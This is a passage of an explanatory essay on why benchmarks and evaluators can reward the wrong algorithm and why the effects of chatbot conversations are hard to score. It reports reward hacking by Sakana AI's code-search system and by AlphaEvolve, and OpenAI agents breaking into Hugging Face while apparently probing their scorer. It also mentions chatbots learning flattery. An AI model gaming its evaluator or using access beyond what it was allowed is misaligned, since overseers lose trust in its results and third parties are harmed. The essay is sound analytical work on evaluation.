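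Their system created 42 proxies and used them to rank 414 programs. It gave a proxy more weight if its ranking agreed with the others', and cut that weight by 10 per cent each round after the proxy was created. For example, a proxy with a typical correlation of 0.6 with the others would start with a weight of 0.6, which would fall to about 0.49 after two rounds. A proxy whose ranking generally disagreed with the others' got no weight. Another LLM, the meta-agent, could raise or lower the weights.

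The best program in this ranking solved the typical new problem with 2,560 variables in about 655,000 steps. The original program, after separate tuning, had solved fewer than half of these problems after 25 million steps. To test whether the combined proxies were responsible for the improvement, Zhang and colleagues ran further searches with other scores. The table shows the largest problem size at which the best program from each search solved more than half of the test problems. That size was 453 at the start of every search.

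| Score that guided the search | Largest size solved |
|---|---|
| Combined proxies with the meta-agent | 1,280 |
| Combined proxies without the meta-agent | 905 |
| One proxy designed by experts, first run | 2,560 |
| One proxy designed by experts, second run | 640 |
| Share of problems solved at size 320 | 453 |

The last score left the search almost no room for improvement, because the starting program could already solve most problems of that size. The experts' proxy did both better and worse than the combined proxies, and its two runs differed by a factor of four. With so few runs, the experiment can't show which score is better.

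Zhang and colleagues also point out a weakness in weighting proxies by agreement. If most of the proxies share a mistake, they will agree with one another and gain weight, while any proxy that avoids the mistake will be weighted less. The meta-agent is supposed to catch such cases, but it is an LLM too and may make the same mistake.

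## When a higher score does not mean a better algorithm

Running a candidate many times averages out luck, and retesting the winner corrects the inflation that comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. Neither corrects an error in the evaluator that affects every run the same way. Such errors undermine the last premise of the argument about measurable tasks, that a better score means a better algorithm.

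### Goodhart's law

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that long-standing statistical relationships, such as those involving the money supply, tended to break down once the authorities relied on them to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

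The law applies to automated search because a search selects whatever raises the score. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score by triggering a fault in the evaluator. A search that tries 100 candidates has a 1 per cent chance of finding such a program. With 10,000 candidates the chance is 63 per cent, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99 per cent. Running more trials is supposed to produce better algorithms, but it also makes a worthless winner more likely. A search that chooses parents by score will then build on that program.

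At least four different things can go wrong, and they need different remedies:

- People or programs test so many candidates on the same problems that the winner suits those problems in particular.
- A model has seen the test problems or their answers during training.
- The evaluator accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones.
- The evaluator accurately measures something other than the quality people want.

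### Reusing a test set

Textbooks have long warned against testing repeatedly on the same data. *Datasets*, a chapter in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Hardt and two colleagues, quotes such warnings from 1973 and 2017. The 2017 warning recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

Repeated scoring on the same test can produce a higher score without a better algorithm. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 answer sheets filled in at random. Each sheet typically scores about 0.4 percentage points above or below 50 per cent. The guesser reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50 per cent, then answers each question by a majority vote of all the sheets. This combined sheet will score about 60 per cent, because the guesser can use the scores to fit the test even though nobody leaked an answer. The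 guesser would still do no better than chance on new questions.

Extra access to a test set can also give a competitor an unfair advantage. In 2015 the Chinese technology company Baidu announced a record on ImageNet. The organisers found that it had used several accounts to make about 200 submissions in six months, when the limit was two a week. Its lead over Google was only about a quarter of a percentage point, so the extra tests may well have helped. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes this as cheating to support marketing claims.

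Other researchers kept to the rules but tested their models on the same ImageNet pictures for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined how much this had inflated the scores. They made a new test set of 10,000 pictures by copying the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, then paid workers on the same online platform to select the ones that showed each object. The table gives results for six of the models they tested.

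| Model | Accuracy on old pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet, the 2012 winner | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, equal to about five years of progress, but the models' ranking barely changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, so more accurate models tended to lose less. When Recht and colleagues did the same experiment on CIFAR-10, each extra point went with about 1.7. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds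 of testing.

Their explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder. To test this, they made three correctly labelled versions of the new test set, which differed in how readily the workers had recognised the object. In one version, an average of 73 per cent of workers had selected each picture, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test set. In another, 93 per cent had, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher. A model's accuracy therefore depends heavily on small decisions by the people who build the test. The experiment doesn't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that wouldn't affect which model is best.

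*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports a similar result from more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could check their progress on one hidden dataset as they worked, and a second was used only once, to decide the winner. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence that competitors had substantially overfitted the first dataset.

### Why benchmarks worked better than expected

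In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt says that benchmarks should not have worked, because researchers put test sets on the internet when, under statistical theory, access should have been tightly restricted. His main explanation for why they worked anyway is that people needed only a dependable ranking, while the theory assumed they needed accuracy figures that would hold on new data.

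Competition also limits how much people learn from a test set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin. The person with 1,000 random answer sheets would gain almost nothing from it, because the trick depends on knowing which sheets scored slightly above 50 per cent and which slightly below. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers already behave somewhat like this leaderboard, because they build on models that set records and mostly ignore the others.

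Another possible reason, suggested by Recht and colleagues, is that researchers train similar networks in similar ways and the networks make many of the same mistakes, so there may be few chances to choose a model that suits the test only by luck. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) cites theoretical work showing that a test set is also much harder to overfit when each picture belongs to one of many categories. The ImageNet replication can't show which of these explanations matters most.

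Automated searches may have less protection against overfitting. They can use every score, including the bad ones, and may test a million programs. On DiscoBench, the LLMs' algorithms fell further behind the standard code on unseen datasets. Recht and colleagues did not find this kind of change in relative performance.

Rankings can also change when the task changes. *Datasets* gives the example of support vector machines, a method that did about as well as neural networks on early tests of reading handwritten digits. This was one reason researchers lost interest in neural networks in the 1990s. Neural networks were later far better on ImageNet, an advantage that had shown up only slightly in tests on small pictures of digits.

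### Having seen the answers

LLMs train on so much web text that it may include the answers to a public test.

SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs that people have fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees the bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. The evaluator then runs tests that the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and used 500 of them to create SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

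The bug reports, the fixes and the discussions around them are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of what models had memorized. For each task, GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the bug report for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, but OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand.

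GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Someone who had never seen the project's later history would have had little chance of guessing either.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had been trained on, and stopped reporting results on it. It found evidence that training on a task made a model more likely to solve it, but didn't estimate how many points this added. OpenAI sells one of the tested models, so it isn't a neutral judge, though it also published evidence against its own model.

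### Rejecting right answers

The same audit found that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. At least 59.4 per cent of these tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

OpenAI wanted to measure whether a program fixed the bug. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests also required particular details of how the fix was written. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool recognise a newer way of labelling data in Python. The tests required a function name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For instance, one task's tests covered three bugs, though its description covered only one.

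The 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 found difficult. This percentage amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A programmer who failed those 82 but solved everything else would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months, so a better programmer had very little room left to score higher.

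OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and also audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. A separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

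This estimate makes the score of 80.3 per cent hard to interpret. If all the broken tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 70 per cent, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of them. Its code may have happened to meet unstated requirements, it may have reproduced the original code from its training data, or the tests may have been too lenient.

### Accepting wrong answers

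Lenient tests are easy to miss because an audit of tasks that models fail will mostly find tests that are too strict. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while the figure from the agents' review was 4.1 per cent.

Wrongly accepting a candidate harms a search more than wrongly rejecting one. A search that loses a good candidate can often find another, but a bad candidate with a high score can become the parent of many more bad ones.

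Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had this problem in February 2025. It announced a system that used LLMs and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics chips, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times on common operations. Sakana wanted programs that did the same calculations in less time, but it measured whether a program passed its correctness check and how long the program took on its test setup. Outside engineers soon found that some of the results were wrong. When they timed one program with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times, it ran roughly three times slower than the standard code. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited weaknesses in the evaluator, withdrew the claims and said it would revise its paper.

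A large speed-up should have prompted a closer look at the evaluator, because experts have spent years improving the standard code for common operations. A fault that added 5 per cent to the measured speed would have been much harder to notice.

More capable agents may investigate an evaluator on their own initiative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

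Even in mathematics, where many checks are exact, writing a good evaluator is difficult. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that the design of the evaluator greatly affected the results. Sometimes they wanted a function that was positive everywhere, but the evaluator could check only finitely many points, and AlphaEvolve exploited the lack of checks elsewhere. It also sometimes produced valid but trivial solutions, and the researchers had to redesign the score to discourage them.

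The researchers had more success with scores that changed gradually. One problem involves arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another. An evaluator could count how many touch, but moving two cylinders closer together wouldn't change the count until they met. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster and better results. This score is a proxy. Cylinders that nearly touch can score well without solving the problem, so the final arrangement still needs an exact check.

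When a problem called for a construction that works for every size, the researchers scored each program on many sizes at once. They also got more general programs by showing AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions for small sizes only. With fewer examples to imitate, it seemed more likely to find the underlying pattern.

### The right score for the wrong quality

An evaluator can mark every answer correctly and still favour the wrong algorithm. *Datasets* reports that TIMIT, an early speech recognition benchmark that DARPA funded, contains recordings of 630 people, only 26 of whom were Black. Suppose a program gets 30 per cent of words wrong for the Black speakers and 10 per cent for everyone else. If each person reads the same amount, its overall error rate is 10.8 per cent. A new version gets 40 per cent wrong for the Black speakers and 9 per cent for everyone else. Its overall error rate is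 10.3 per cent, so it scores better than the old version even though it is worse for the people the old version already misheard most.

These error rates are made up, but *Datasets* cites a 2020 study that found racial disparities in the accuracy of commercial speech recognition.

Construct validity is how well a test represents the quality it is supposed to measure. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks for "general" abilities lack it. One of their examples is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Its creators informally asked colleagues for task ideas, then narrowed down the 30 proposals partly for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. The resulting eight or nine tasks were all in English and didn't systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, such as handling negation.

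ImageNet also covers the world unevenly. About 45 per cent of the pictures in its 2011 version came from the United States, and only about 1 per cent each from China and India. Its 1,000 competition categories include 118 breeds of dog.

Raji and colleagues object mainly to the conclusions people draw from such tests. When a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, the company called the result an important milestone toward general AI. They argue that adding more tasks wouldn't justify this claim, because any dataset is finite and reflects the choices of the people who made it. They recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks with a known use, alongside other methods such as studying a system's errors.

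The choice of tasks can also decide which model wins. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of 55 language models on the eight SuperGLUE tasks and ranked the models on every possible subset of those tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and the top three places were filled in nearly 60 different ways. Across 19 image tasks, the correlation between the ranking on a single task and the overall ranking averaged about 0.6, and for some tasks it was negative.

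They add that seven of GLUE's eight tasks involve comparing pieces of text, which favours some neural network designs over others. A different but equally reasonable set of tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop other designs. Reviewers also start to expect results on a benchmark as it becomes popular, so a new approach with strengths elsewhere has more difficulty attracting attention.

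These results are compatible with the stable rankings in the ImageNet replication, because the two studies tested different things. Recht and colleagues changed the pictures but kept the task the same. Their models ranged from 21 to 83 per cent accuracy on the original pictures, so most of the differences were too large for small changes to reverse. Dehghani and colleagues changed the tasks and looked at the order of the best models, which tend to have similar scores. Even in the replication, the top model fell to third place. A benchmark can therefore reliably separate good models from poor ones without showing which of the top five is best.

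Defenders of benchmarks accept much of this criticism. Hardt lists the standard complaints, including gaming and bias, and agrees with all of them. He replies that benchmarks have nevertheless driven most of the progress in machine learning, and that critics should explain why. *Datasets* adds that researchers have no obvious alternative. If every team collected its own test data, differences between the datasets would outweigh the differences between the models, as they did when Recht and colleagues tried to copy ImageNet.

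*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the 2024 Nobel Prize for predicting protein shapes as the first for benchmark-driven research. The prize is good evidence that competition on a benchmark can produce a valuable algorithm. But the benchmark in this case, the CASP contest, compared predictions with protein shapes measured in the laboratory, which is very close to what biologists want to know. The prize therefore supports Raji and colleagues' preference for concrete tasks, but we can learn little from it about tests of general ability.

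### What the remedies miss

Hidden tests are the usual protection against overfitting and memorised answers. The Netflix competition kept about three million film ratings secret, used half of them for the running leaderboard and saved the other half to choose the winner. But hidden tests can still be wrong, as were many of the tests that SWE-bench hid from the models. Secrecy also makes such mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Secret data from the same source as the public data will usually have the same gaps. Holding back a third of TIMIT's speakers, for example, wouldn't have made the rest more representative.

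A hidden test also becomes less secret with use, so some researchers keep adding questions that current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a mathematical proof that progress under this method can stall after a few rounds.

Exact checks avoid many disputes about whether an answer is right. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents a benchmark of hard mathematical problems in which a fixed program checks every proposed solution. If nobody has solved a problem, a model also can't have memorized a published solution. But an exact check verifies only the property it tests. For example, the check on AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method was exact, but the number of multiplications was a loose proxy for speed.

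Automatic checks also can't confirm some correct results. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. Lean verified the proof for a three-dimensional construction. In four dimensions, the proof involved more advanced mathematics that the AI system writing the Lean proofs couldn't handle. There was also no exact formula for the size of the sets to compare with the actual sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

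Independent reruns exposed the problem with Sakana's results, partly because the company had published its code. Reruns can reveal careless timing, lucky seeds and results that depend on one laboratory's setup, but they won't reveal a faulty test if the second team uses the same test. Anyone who reran a model on SWE-bench Verified would have got about the same score, with the same correct fixes marked wrong. Engineers had to read the tasks one by one to find those errors, and even then the two reviews of SWE-bench Pro differed by 49 tasks.

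These remedies don't help when a score accurately measures the wrong quality. If a chatbot learns to flatter people because they rate flattering answers highly, new users whose ratings weren't used in its training will probably rate it highly too. The average rating will be precise, and another team that repeats the survey will get a similar result.

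## Why the consequences of conversation are hard to score

People can say whether they like a reply as soon as they read it, but it may take months to find out whether it did them any good. Suppose Dana loses her job and tells her friend Sam. He could write, "They'll regret it. Take the summer off, you've earned it," or he could ask, "How many months' rent have you got saved?" The comforting reply will probably please her more, but it will harm her if it persuades her to stop looking for work until her savings run out. The question about rent could just as easily harm her, by discouraging her so much that she puts off applying for anything, and a few weeks' rest might be what she needs.

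### Three things to score

We could score the quality of a reply, meaning how well it responds to what came before. Strangers could judge this from a transcript. We could also score the success of the exchange, meaning whether the people in it got what they wanted. If Dana wanted help with a budget and came away with one, the exchange succeeded even if some of Sam's replies were clumsy. Only a third kind of score would measure consequences, which are the later effects on the people involved, such as whether Dana finds work, how she feels by then, and whether she and Sam are still friends.

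In some conversations, such as buying a train ticket from a chatbot, the difference between good replies and good effects hardly matters, because good replies lead to the booking the customer wanted. Researchers have long known how to score such systems. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) mentions PARADISE, a 1997 framework that includes a measure of whether the system completed its task. Open conversation has no such test, and *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (2017) describes scoring it automatically as an open question because acceptable replies vary so much.

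### What a search would need

According to verifier's law, AI should learn most easily where checks are objective, fast and plentiful. Checks on how Sam's reply affects Dana meet almost none of these conditions.

There is no agreed right answer. Dana's friends might disagree about which reply is better because they want different things for her. Knowing the outcomes wouldn't always settle the disagreement. If one reply leads to a dull job in three weeks and the other to a good job in six months, people will still disagree about which was better.

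The feedback is also slow. A search that builds on its best candidates must wait for each round of scores before starting the next round. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to the program that found its 48-multiplication method. If each round took six months, 15 rounds would take seven and a half years.

Sam also can't try both replies on Dana from the same starting point, the way a robot in a simulated maze can start from the same spot a thousand times. If he sends the comforting reply first, she will already have read it when he asks about rent. Waiting a month doesn't help, because by then she will have less savings and may have had several rejections.

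People also respond differently to the same reply. Suppose the comforting reply raises well-being by half a point for half of all people and lowers it by half a point for the rest. Its average effect is zero, so a search guided by the average would treat it as harmless and useless. To find the difference, we would have to measure the effect in each group separately. Detecting a difference between the effects in two equal groups takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

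Studies can easily miss differences in effects between groups. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an app called Flourish over a university semester. The researchers found no statistically significant variation in its effects by demographic group or by people's mental health at the start. This is weak evidence that the app works equally well for everyone, because a trial large enough to detect the average effect may be far too small to detect moderate differences between groups.

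Finally, the other person reacts to what is said. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better right after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially about negative topics. Each side changed the other's messages. The chatbot matched each person's emotional tone while staying positive overall, and people gradually took on its positive tone.

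Recorded conversations are hard to use as test problems because each message depends on the ones before it. A packing rule can't change the sizes of the items that arrive, so we can test every rule on the same sequence. But if we replace Sam's second message in a transcript, Dana's third message still answers the original one.

### The reply nobody sent

To know what the comforting reply did for Dana, we would have to compare two outcomes:

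$$\text{effect} = Y_{\text{comfort}} - Y_{\text{rent}},$$

where $Y$ might be her well-being after six months. We can observe only one of them. For a packing rule, the evaluator can run first fit on 4, 5, 6, 5, then run the gap rule on the same four items. Dana gets one reply, and nobody sees what the other would have done.

Comparing many people who received different replies can mislead us, because friends don't choose their replies at random. Suppose 200 people lose their jobs, and nothing anyone says to them affects whether they find work within six months. Half are confident, and 80 per cent of them will find work in that time. The other half are discouraged, and only 40 per cent of them will. Friends ask 80 of the confident people and 20 of the discouraged ones about rent, and comfort the other 100.

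| | Asked about rent | Comforted |
|---|---|---|
| Confident people who find work | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Discouraged people who find work | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| Total | 72 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

The question about rent appears to raise the chance of finding work by 24 percentage points, although in this example neither reply has any effect.

Conversations are also hard to score because the people in them help create what we want to score. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) proves that comparing the outcomes of different conversations mixes the effect of what people said with differences between the people who said it. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020) finds a similar problem in using records of past conversations to decide who should handle the next one. A helper may have had warm, successful conversations partly because friendly people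 happened to contact them.

Random assignment solves part of the problem. If researchers toss a coin to assign each person to one of two chatbots, the two groups should be alike on average, and a difference in their outcomes estimates the effect of getting one chatbot instead of the other. This is enough to score a whole chatbot as a candidate, but it doesn't show which of the chatbot's messages helped, because the conversations diverge after its first message.

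In the Flourish trial, loneliness fell over the semester among students who used the app, but it also fell among those who didn't, probably because they were all settling in. The app's effect was the extra decline among its users. Without the comparison group, the researchers would have credited the app with the whole improvement.

### Partners that can start again

Simulated partners avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can save a copy of one and reload it later. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* used saved copies to test learning rules alongside a partner that was also learning. In one task, two simulated robots each had to reach a landmark. One robot learned with Disco103, a rule from the DiscoRL project. The team's score rose by 1.066 after brief training.

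The researchers then paired the trained robot with a copy of its partner from before training. This pair scored 0.119 less than the two untrained robots had. The trained robot had therefore become slightly worse at working with its original partner, even though the team had improved much. The improvement came from what the partner had learned and from habits that worked only when both robots had them.

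A second task was Overcooked, a game in which two players share a cramped kitchen and deliver soup. The table compares Disco103 with MAPPO, a human-designed method.

| | With its training partner | With ten unfamiliar partners | With the same ten, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 18.5 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Disco103 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

MAPPO did far better than Disco103 with the partner it had trained with, but far worse with unfamiliar partners. MAPPO players spent 28 per cent of the time bumping into or blocking unfamiliar partners, compared with 13 per cent for Disco103 players. Both methods did worse with unfamiliar partners after training than before.

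Something similar may happen between people. Dana may know from long experience that Sam shows concern by asking blunt questions. A chatbot that asked strangers the same questions could get a very different response. Scores from pairs who have adapted to each other may therefore be a poor guide to how either will do with someone new.

These experiments greatly simplify conversation. The partners were programs, the tasks had fixed scores, and the results were available as soon as a game ended. The researchers acknowledge that testing with a range of artificial partners is not the same as testing with people. The decline in the robot task was also temporary. After eight times as much training, the robot did much better with unfamiliar partners than it had at the start. Even in these simple tasks, the researchers needed a saved copy of the original partner to see what one learner had contributed,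 which is not possible with a person like Dana.

### How many people it would take

Without saved copies, researchers have to compare groups of people, and they need large groups to detect small effects. If one chatbot improved people's well-being by an average of 0.1 standard deviations more than another, the difference would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* points out that even a small effect on well-being matters when millions of people talk to chatbots every day.

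Trials commonly aim for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. This means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For an effect of $d$ standard deviations, the number of people in each group must be about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}.$$

With $d = 0.1$, this comes to about 1,570. The table shows what happens with other effects.

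| Effect, in standard deviations | People per group | People for 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 390,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1.6 million |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 6.3 million |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 39 million |

A search for a packing rule can test 1,000 candidates using only computer time, but testing chatbots requires people. Testing a million chatbots, roughly the number of programs FunSearch sampled, would take about 1.6 billion people, or 1,600 per chatbot.

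Even 1.6 million people may not be enough for 1,000 candidates. If none of the candidates had any effect, about 50 would still appear to have one at the 5 per cent level. Limiting the chance of even one false alarm to 5 per cent would take roughly 4,800 people per group, about three times as many. Searches also often progress by small steps, and detecting that a new version is only 0.02 standard deviations better than its parent takes tens of thousands of people (last row of the table).

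Dropping poor candidates early would reduce these numbers. But that requires an early sign of which ones are poor, and a quick reaction to a reply can be misleading.

### Scoring the words of a reply

Researchers first tried to score open conversation automatically by looking only at the quality of replies. They borrowed measures from machine translation, such as BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a program's output shares with a human's. This works reasonably well for translation because two good translations of a sentence often share many words, but two good replies may share none. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests going to see a film. A second person declines, while the program agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. The program's reply is reasonable but gets a BLEU score of 0.

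To test these measures, Liu and colleagues had 25 volunteers rate replies from 1 to 5. They used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, with five possible replies to each. The table shows how closely several measures followed the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none.

| | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, using phrases of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
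| METEOR, which also matches synonyms | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE, which looks for words in the same order | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

No automatic measure had a statistically significant correlation with human ratings on the Ubuntu conversations. On Twitter, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when the researchers removed punctuation and common words such as "the", so part of the correlation had little to do with meaning.

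Other measures compared the meanings of words instead of the words themselves, and also did badly. In one Twitter conversation, someone said they had never felt so sad. The volunteers gave a low score to the reply "i'm just so happy for you", but these measures gave it a high one, probably because the reply the person actually received contained "welcome", which often appears in similar contexts to "happy".

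The volunteers agreed closely, but people might still disagree about Sam's replies. One of the five replies to each conversation came at random from elsewhere, so it was usually easy to recognize as bad. The volunteers also judged only whether a reply was appropriate, and both of Sam's replies are appropriate.

Liu and colleagues suggested training a program to predict human ratings, but said that learning to judge replies might be no easier than learning to write them. If so, conversation lacks the difference in difficulty between checking and solving that Wei's argument depends on, even if we ignore the conversation's later effects.

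### Sensible and specific

Google researchers Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) took a different approach with a chatbot called Meena. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, they had paid workers judge whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The final score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

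The researchers needed the second question, whether a reply was specific, because a program can make sense by saying almost nothing. They built one that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". The workers judged 70 per cent of its replies sensible, against 62 per cent for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. None of the simple program's replies were specific, so its final score was 35 per cent, against 51 per cent for DialoGPT.

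In free conversation, the full version of Meena scored 79 per cent and people scored 86. People lost points mainly on specificity. They made sense 97 per cent of the time, which implies that only about 75 per cent of what they said was specific. That lower figure probably reflects the scoring method more than a weakness in how people talk, since an ordinary "that's nice" counts as a failure.

Adiwardana and colleagues also found that perplexity could serve as a quick, automatic substitute for human ratings. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word in text that people wrote, so lower is better. Across versions of Meena, it accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the workers' scores. The researchers could therefore improve the chatbot without asking people to judge every version. Even open conversation can be scored quickly and usefully if the goal is to sound like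 a person.

But the workers often disagreed about individual replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.42 on whether a reply made sense and 0.30 on whether it was specific. Both of Sam's replies would probably pass both tests, as would "I'm not surprised, you were always late." Adiwardana and colleagues described their score as a proxy for human likeness, and a humanlike reply can still be unkind or give terrible advice.

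### Passing as a person

The Turing test is a more direct measure of human likeness. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. The interrogator talked to a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human.

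The researchers told some of the LLMs to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were making a real effort. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human over 1,023 games.

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
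| Llama 3.1 with character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 with the character scored significantly higher, so interrogators took it for the human more often than they chose the real human. Jones and Bergen also ran 396 15-minute games with another 205 people, using GPT-5 and Llama. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models could pass as human in these longer conversations too.

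The Turing test is also a conversation task, but unlike Dana's case it has a right answer, which is available within minutes, and its effects can be large. Distinguishing a true success rate of 73 per cent from 50 per cent takes only about 35 games, although each game needs two people.

Results still depend on who takes part. Llama with the character did 20 percentage points better against online workers than against undergraduates. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that an LLM also passed in Finland, in Finnish, and argues that the test's outcomes aren't properties of models alone. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) says that the classical test covers only a narrow part of natural conversation.

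The test also measures how human a chatbot seems, which is quite different from how much good it does. Instructions to use slang and play an introvert doubled GPT-4.5's success rate but taught it nothing about helping people. Interrogators most often cited writing style, such as a typo, as the reason for their decisions. Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models". Sam would pass whichever reply he sent, but a chatbot that truthfully told Dana it was a program would lose every game, even though it might help her make a budget.

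### Is it only a matter of cost?

The consequences of conversation can arguably be scored, though doing so takes a lot of work. Researchers have already measured some of them. The Flourish trial followed students for a semester, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomised study that measured loneliness, isolation from other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. A company with 100 million users would need less than 2 per cent of them to fill 1,000 groups of 1,570 people. Careful preparation might also make the checking less work, as answer keys do in mathematics.

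This argument holds for several of the difficulties. With enough money, researchers can test a chatbot with many kinds of partner and recruit more people, which reduces noise and reveals differences between groups. Random assignment also makes up for the missing counterfactual when the goal is to measure an average effect, because a similar group can stand in for the same people tested twice. For an outcome most people agree is bad, such as loneliness, a large enough trial can produce a meaningful score.

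Money is much less useful for saving time. Researchers can run 1,000 trials at once, but if each round of a search builds on the last, they still have to wait for each round's results. The systems may become unavailable before then. Jones and Bergen couldn't include GPT-4.5 in their 15-minute test because OpenAI had already withdrawn it. A chatbot's effect on people's careers could take years to measure, and the chatbot may no longer be in use by then.

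Testing bad candidates can also harm people. Most programs that a search produces are bad, and the evaluator simply discards them. In a trial, however, a bad candidate gives bad advice to 1,570 people who have lost their jobs. Researchers can screen candidates first and stop a trial early, but the more carefully they do this, the fewer unusual ideas they can test.

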